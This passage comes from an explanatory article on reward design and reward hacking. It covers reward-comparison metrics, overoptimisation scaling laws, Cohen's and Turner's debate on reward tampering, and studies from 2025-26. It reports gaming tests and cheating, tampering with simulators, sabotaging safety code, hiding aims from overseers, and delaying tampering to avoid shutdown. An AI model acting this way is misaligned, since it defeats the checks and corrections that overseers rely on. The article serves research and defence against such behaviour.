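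Other researchers think the model had memorised the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them and Llama3.1-8B for 3.8%, according to figures in Gupta and Joshi's survey. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the training on randomly generated calculations that the model couldn't have memorised. Only correct rewards gave steady improvement, and reversed rewards made performance collapse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that poor rewards activate stored answers.

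*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) challenges the clipping explanation. As Gupta and Joshi summarise it, clipping has too small an effect to provide a learning signal, and random rewards can also help strong models outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) places more emphasis on the starting model and the prompt. If the model can already produce useful behaviour from the prompt, some random updates will reinforce that behaviour.

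The size of the gains is also in doubt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including Shao and colleagues', after comparing them with official releases and standardised evaluations. The Python prompt supports their concern, because adding that one sentence produced about 70% of the improvement that random rewards did. Whatever causes the gains, a researcher who tests a new reward only on this model and this benchmark can't tell whether the reward contained any useful information.

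### Comparing reward functions without training

Designers can sometimes compare two reward functions directly, which takes much less computation than training an agent with each. Subtracting one from the other is a poor comparison because rescaling and potential-based shaping change the numbers but not the ranking of policies. Reward functions related in these ways form an equivalence class.

*Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Summa and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent has two actions that lead to the same next state. Rewards of 0.7 and 0.4 are equivalent to 0.3 and 0, because only the difference of 0.3 affects the choice. A comparison of reward functions should therefore first replace each one with a standard member of its class of equivalent functions. Similarly, when a language model is trained on groups of answers,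 adding a constant to every reward for one prompt does not affect training.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues introduced the best-known distance, EPIC, in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). Its first step removes any shaping:

$$C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are a random state, action and next state, drawn independently, with both states from the same distribution. Any shaping potentials in $R$ cancel. The second step calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions, so their scale doesn't matter. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

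EPIC doesn't require a model of the environment, but as a result its random transitions include impossible ones, which is its main weakness. In version A of the corridor, only six of the 25 ordered pairs of cells are moves the agent can make. A reward model may output nonsense for a jump from cell 1 to cell 5, and this affects the distance even though the jump never happens. In 2022, Wulfe and colleagues reduced the problem with DARD, which uses a model of the environment to stay close to realistic transitions.

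A year later, Skalse, Farnik and colleagues introduced a family of distances called STARC, which use the environment's actual transition probabilities. One version chooses a reference policy and replaces the reward for each action with how much better or worse that action is than following the policy. It then scales the resulting list of numbers to length 1 and measures the ordinary distance between two lists, which can be at most 2. With "always move right" as the reference policy and a discount factor of 0.9, version A gives −7.1, −1.71 and −1.9 for moving left from cells 2, 3 and 4, and 0 for every move right. Other rewards compare with it as follows:

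| Change to the reward | Largest change to one reward | Distance | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything by 10 | 90 | 0 | Deliver |
| Add shaping based on distance to the parcel | 3 | 0 | Deliver |
| Pay 2 for the coin | 1 | 0.05 | Deliver |
| Pay 9 for the coin | 8 | 1.41 | Take the coin |

Skalse and colleagues proved that STARC distances give upper and lower bounds on how much an agent can lose, in the worst case, by optimising one reward instead of another. However, to compute these distances, the designer needs the transition probabilities, which are rarely available outside small environments or simulators.

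All these distances also require something to compare the reward with. The correct reward function is usually unknown, so a designer may only be able to compare two candidates with each other, or compare a reward model with a small set of careful human scores. The average distance can be small even when the error in a rare situation is large. Two rewards at a distance of zero can also differ in how easy they are to learn from, as the two choices of potentials in the corridor showed.

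### An order for checking a reward signal

The cheapest checks come first, since they can save a training run.

1. Check the reward against about a dozen hand-ranked outcomes, including a failure, doing nothing and a slow success. If a second candidate reward is available and the environment is small enough, calculate the distance between the two as well.

2. Collect attempts from the model that is about to be trained and have careful people grade them. Measure false positives and false negatives separately. With 400 wrong answers, a false-positive rate of 5% has a margin of about 2 percentage points either way. Finding no false positives in 300 wrong answers still leaves a rate of up to 1% plausible.

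3. Look for a pattern in the errors. Grade some attempts twice, because verdicts that change suggest random error. Then rewrite correct answers in other forms, and submit an empty answer, a lone punctuation mark and a confident opening with nothing after it. Fix any false positive that the model could easily learn to repeat, even if it is rare.

4. List the features that always accompany success in training, such as a position, a colour or a phrase. Create some episodes that separate them from the goal, and keep others for testing.

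5. Run a short training session alongside a control with random rewards. For a language model, use at least two model families and some problems newer than the models. If the control improves as much, the gain is no evidence that the reward is accurate.

6. During the full run, have a more reliable grader score a sample of attempts, and compare its average with the training reward. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the verifier's errors on the model's own outputs at both the start and the end of training. In one study outside reinforcement learning, a verifier without reference answers correctly rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. If the training reward keeps rising while the reliable score stalls or falls, stop the run and examine the attempts on which the two graders disagree.

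## Checking whether the agent pursues the goal or only the signal

A reward signal can pass every check before training and still fail later, because training shifts the agent towards whatever earns the most reward, including behaviour that was previously too rare for anyone to have tested. If some of that behaviour earns more reward than it should, the agent learns to do it often.

### The boat that never finished the race

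OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that researchers trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, with the game's score as the reward. Players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game gives no direct reward for progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that a high score would mean a good race.

The agent found an isolated lagoon and circled there, timing its turns to hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% higher on average than human players. Its score was also higher than is possible by completing the course in the normal way.

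Hitting the targets earned more reward than finishing the race, like collecting the endless coins in version B of the corridor. DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy, which can happen when shaping isn't potential-based. The learning algorithm worked as it should, and the agent looked better than a person when judged only by its score. Counting finished races would have revealed the problem immediately.

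OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations, since nearly everyone tries to finish the race, or adding human ratings of whole episodes. It also suggested learning a common-sense reward from many similar games, but warned that an agent that has played many games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving the road as unimportant even where it is dangerous.

### Why optimisation finds the errors

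Best-of-n sampling is a simple way to optimise a language model's answers. The model writes $n$ answers to a question, and a program keeps the one with the highest reward. Suppose that each reward is the answer's true quality $X$ plus an independent random error $Z$, and that both are normally distributed with an average of zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that an answer with reward $r$ then has an expected quality of

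$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=r] = r\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the two variances are equal, an answer with a reward of 4 has an expected quality of only 2, because the program selects partly for lucky errors. But a higher reward still means higher expected quality, so random errors of this kind can't explain why more optimisation would make answers worse.

A rare, large error can. Suppose both variances are 1, but one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that earns a reward of 10 although its quality is −5. The trick then wins whenever it appears:

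| Answers compared | Chance that the trick appears | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 5% | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| 200 | 18% | 5.0 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 8.0 | −2.3 |

The reward rises all the way down the table, while quality rises and then falls. A check of 300 random answers before training would miss the trick 74% of the time. Once the agent has found the trick, reinforcement learning can make the trick more frequent with each update.

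### Over-optimising a reward model

Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall with language models. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they replaced the raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

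The gold score rose at first and later fell. To describe the curve, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the optimised policy differs from the original one. If $d$ is its square root, the gain in gold score is

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy, and a larger $\beta$ makes the decline start sooner. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and falls to zero at twice that distance. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. The researchers proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it successfully with up to 60,000.

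Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores. Optimisation helped a larger language model less than a smaller one, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A penalty for moving away from the original policy had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

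Their experiment left open how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the gain in true reward:

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards, $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of possible answers relevant to a particular prompt. With $p = 0.5$ and 1,000 comparisons, the logarithm is about 6.9, so allowing a divergence above 6.9 doesn't raise the limit. A million comparisons would raise the limit by only about 41%.

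Aouad and colleagues tested the square-root-logarithm pattern with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The pattern explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. But the formula is an upper bound, so it indicates when further optimisation stops being useful but not how far the true reward may fall after that.

### A capable agent with a fixed objective

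In these examples the harm was small, and the designers could correct the reward afterwards. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that sufficiently capable agents would cause far greater harm. In their model, a designer has preferences over outcomes, $r^*$, and conveys them to the agent once, in advance, as a proxy reward $\hat r$. The agent knows how the environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The objective is consequentialist, meaning that it depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent reached them.

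Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold $V^\dagger$, which they set between the results of two agents that don't know the designer's preferences. The first agent also knows nothing about its environment, so it is useless but mostly harmless. A robot with an untrained network, for example, falls over and stays there. The second agent is highly capable and maximises an arbitrary reward function. It is much more dangerous, because it might rearrange the world to increase a meaningless reward.

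Their main theorem gives the least information about the designer's preferences that the proxy must contain to keep a fully capable agent above the threshold:

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; d_{\text{KL}}\Big(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\Big\|\,\text{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\Big)$$

$\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises the best reward function that contains no information about the preferences or the environment. The second factor is the KL divergence between two weighted coin flips, and it grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. For each outcome, there is some chance that a capable agent can bring it about, and $p_{\text{att}}$ is the highest of these chances. The proxy needs to identify roughly $1/p_{\text{att}}$ safe outcomes, because any single one may be impossible to reach.

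If the threshold is 0.5, $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ is 0.001 and $p_{\text{att}}$ is one in a million, the second factor is about 4 bits, so the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. One comparison between two outcomes provides at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 million comparisons, which a large company could collect. The requirement becomes impossible to meet only if safe or reachable outcomes are much rarer than this, as Marklund and colleagues believe they are. They suggest illustrative, unmeasured figures for a coding agent: describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the proxy might need millions or billions of outcomes.

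The theorem also assumes that knowing the reward for one outcome doesn't help predict the reward for any other. A second theorem lets groups of similar outcomes share a reward, but still assumes that the rewards for different groups are independent. Human preferences are more regular, since a simple rule such as "no blackouts" covers a huge number of otherwise different outcomes. The main uncertainty in applying the result is probably how much this regularity reduces the requirement.

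Limiting how strongly the agent optimises a proxy can help. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition and with even a little information about the preferences, gently optimising some proxy produces better results than an uninformed policy. They call this Goldilocks' Law, but their proof doesn't show how to find the right proxy or how much to optimise it.

In their abstract, Marklund and colleagues apply their results to any objective from modern industrial AI development, but their conclusion is more limited. They acknowledge there that a deployed model with fixed parameters isn't explicitly optimising an objective, and they leave the safety of such models to future work. They also suggest that designers could avoid the problem by continually updating the reward, since the theorem covers only a reward set in advance.

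### Reward hacking and reward tampering

Reward hacking means obtaining high reward without achieving the intended goal. Reward tampering means obtaining it by changing the process that produces or records the reward. Collecting coins forever in version B is hacking, because the environment gives reward for each coin exactly as the designer specified. Covering the sensor in cell 5 so that it registers a delivery on every step would be tampering.

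Marklund and colleagues give an example of both hacking and tampering. A coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent hacks the reward by loosening these limits, which does reduce the number of outages but makes a catastrophic blackout more likely. It also tampers with the simulator so that its code keeps passing the tests.

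The two problems need different remedies. A designer can discourage the looser limits by including the risk of a blackout in the reward. But a better formula doesn't prevent the agent from tampering with the simulator that supplies the numbers. The designer also has to block the agent's access to the simulator, or make sure the agent has nothing to gain from changing it.

### Why an agent might test its own reward

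In 2022, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably tamper with its reward. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument by imagining a box that displays a number from 0 to 1, showing exactly how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward.

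The agent's reward may be the number on the box or the number the camera sees. Both explanations fit everything the agent has experienced, because nothing has come between the box and the camera, so the two numbers have always been the same. More data of this kind won't show which explanation is right, but the agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, and the agent will learn that it can get more reward by controlling what the camera sees than by improving the world.

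The argument has six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It doesn't start out regarding the intended explanation as vastly more likely than the one about the recorded number.
4. Testing the difference costs little.
5. The agent's possible actions include some that would give it lasting control over its reward, which Cohen thinks would mean taking over the world.
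6. It can beat less capable opponents, including people who try to stop it, if winning is possible.

The corridor example shows how the second, third and fourth assumptions work together. Suppose a new parcel appears after each delivery, so an agent that delivers parcels averages 3.33 points per step. Suppose also that covering the sensor, if it works, would make it record 10 points on every step. An agent that tries this loses one delivery, or 10 points, and success would gain it 6.67 points on every later step. If the agent estimates a 1% chance of success, trying is worthwhile when more than 150 steps remain. If it estimates a one in a million chance, more than 1.5 million steps must remain.

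Cohen gives chess as a case where the third assumption fails. A chess agent would have little reason to consider an explanation of its reward that involves the Earth, a computer and a program that evaluates the game, because "I get reward for winning" is much simpler. An agent that already has to understand computers and cameras to do its job needs to add only a little to its model of the world to form the more complex kind of explanation.

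One of the interviewers suggested covering the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the agent could still believe reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone has marked it invalid. This explanation is slightly more complicated, and he left open whether an agent would disregard it if enough complications were added.

Designers can also try to make one of the other assumptions fail. An agent that cares only about its next few rewards has little to gain from an experiment. Cohen has also designed agents that judge each plan by the worst result they consider plausible. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) develops a related idea, in which real rewards lie between 0 and 1 but the agent believes that a large negative reward, $-L$, is also possible. Once the agent is used to high rewards, it avoids new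 schemes that might lead to $-L$. For example, if familiar behaviour earns 0.9 and $L$ is 999, the agent will reject a scheme that would otherwise earn 1 if it believes the chance of receiving $-L$ is more than one in 10,000. The same caution would probably make it reject some useful new ideas.

### Why reward might not become the agent's aim

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that training an agent with reward probably won't make it a "reward optimizer", even if it becomes very capable. A reward optimizer reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. For example, it would rather receive the reward for eating pizza than eat the pizza.

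His argument starts from the policy-gradient update, which strengthens the computations that led to a rewarded action, whether or not the agent observes the reward. If the agent has never tampered with its sensor, no reward has reinforced tampering.

The boat shows how an agent can earn high reward without aiming for it. Suppose that early in training it circled in the lagoon by chance and hit some targets. Updates would then make circling more and more likely, and the boat would rarely reach the finish line. The network would not need to represent the score for this to happen. CoinRun also fits Turner's view. An agent trained to reach a coin learned to run to the end of the level, which had only accompanied the reward.

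A common reply is that an agent may still come to seek reward, even if the argument shows that it need not. Reinforcement strengthens whatever computation led to success, and that could include working out what the scorer rewards and doing it. On a single task, this strategy may have no advantage over a simple habit. But if training covers thousands of tasks with different scorers, the strategy is useful on all of them, while each habit is useful on only a few.

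Cohen makes a similar point about an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, the agent has to find out what each game rewards, so it must treat something it observes, such as the score on the screen, as evidence of its goal. It could then interfere with that observation. He also doubts that an agent could, without trying to maximise reward, become far better at it than any person.

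The reply is even more direct for agents that plan. MuZero searches for good moves with a learned model, so it explicitly uses predicted reward to choose them. Turner added a note in 2023 that his essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, which train a policy without such a model. These methods don't include MuZero, but they do include PPO, which many developers have used to train language models.

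Both sides also appeal to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet many people don't try to have as many children as possible. This suggests that a selection process doesn't pass on its criterion as a goal. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and can act only on real lives, so it hasn't had time to adapt people to sperm banks, for example. A training algorithm with a model of the world could generate imaginary situations in which an old habit no longer leads to reward, and train the agent on those.

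Part of the disagreement is about wording. Cohen says that "the agent believes reward comes from winning at chess" and "the agent just wants to win at chess" describe the same agent, but he prefers the first because it shows that the agent must have a strong bias towards one explanation of its rewards. Turner's argument is convincing as a warning that reward-seeking isn't automatic, but less so as a prediction about agents that train on many tasks and can read about how developers score them.

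### What evidence would settle it

Most examples of reward hacking can't settle the dispute. If an agent received reward for a trick during training and then repeats it, it may be seeking reward or following a habit. More informative tests give the agent a choice that training never reinforced:

| Test | An agent that seeks reward | An agent with reinforced habits |
|---|---|---|
| It learns of a new way to raise the recorded reward without doing the task | Uses it | Continues with the task |
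| It learns that the scorer now rewards something else | Changes its behaviour immediately | Changes only after more training |
| It learns that nobody will score this episode | May stop making an effort | Continues as before |

An agent that ignores the new option may not have understood it, so researchers need to check its understanding separately, for example by asking it to predict the reward for each action. They should also repeat the test with many tasks and scorers, because a single result could reflect a habit carried over from something similar in training.

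By Cohen's argument, a very capable agent that cared about long-term reward would avoid tampering until it could do so safely, because people would notice even a little tampering and switch the agent off. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence about a more capable agent, particularly if the agent can tell it is being tested.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a pretrained language model about ways to cheat on programming tests, either by training it on artificial documents or through its prompt. One cheat was to make a program exit with a code that the test software treats as success, without passing the tests. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the model on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because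 they were vulnerable to such cheating.

The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in situations where it had not been rewarded for doing so. When the researchers asked it to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. When they asked about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about how to hide its real aims. Further training on chat conversations made it behave well in chats, but it continued to misbehave in agentic tasks.

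Neither simple account predicts all of this. The sabotage earned no reward, so a desire for reward doesn't obviously explain it, and it went far beyond a habit of cheating on tests. Another result suggests that what cheating meant to the model also mattered. When the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated in more than 99% of attempts, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. Training rewarded the same behaviour in both cases, but the model learned different things from it. This supports Turner's view that a reward's effect depends on the computations it reinforces. However, the researchers had taught the model how to cheat, so the study doesn't show how often a model would discover such methods by itself.

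Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In June 2026, METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. Suppose a model completes 40% of tasks of a certain length honestly and cheats on another 20%. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure and 60% if it counts as success, so the scoring rule determines whether tasks of that length fall within its time horizon.

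In August 2026, METR reported that the AI agents involved in the July attack on the company Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their evaluation's scorer worked. An agent that seeks reward might do this, but so might one that had learned to investigate scorers because doing so led to success in training. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know what the agents do when knowing how the scorer works can't improve their score.

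### What to check in a trained agent

**A second measure that is never used in training can serve as a check.** It should be as close as possible to the intended goal, even if it is slow or expensive. For the boat, it could be the share of races finished. For a language model, it can be the more reliable grader that scores samples during the run, as long as its scores never become part of the reward.

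The second score becomes less trustworthy each time a team uses it to make a choice. A team that tries 20 reward functions and keeps the one with the best second score has partly selected for errors in that score, as in best-of-n sampling. Stopping a run when the second score falls is a much milder form of selection and is usually worthwhile. A team that does either should keep a third measure unused until the final evaluation.

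**Reading the episodes with the highest reward** is the easiest way to look for errors in the agent's favour, because optimisation pushes them to the top of the ranking. In the earlier example, about ten of 10,000 answers would contain the trick, and they would have the ten highest rewards. Someone who read those ten would see the trick, while someone who read ten random answers would have a 1% chance of seeing it. Episodes that earned their reward unusually quickly are also useful to read, as are those where the agent edited a file or setting that it didn't need for the task.

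A designer can test the agent in situations where the signal and the goal disagree. In the corridor, the designer could add a switch that makes the sensor record a delivery, then see whether the agent uses the switch or delivers the parcel. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2026) gives coding agents tests that contradict their written instructions. A solution that follows the instructions can't pass, so every pass is a sign of cheating. The designer should also include tasks where doing the right thing earns no reward, since an agent that ignores an obvious trick may still give up when the goal no longer earns reward.

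These tests should resemble the agent's real work. In Anthropic's study, the model looked safe in chat conversations while it was still sabotaging code in other settings. Tests for tampering also have to give the agent something it can really change, so they should run on an isolated copy of the system, and the designer should keep a separate record of the original reward out of the agent's reach.
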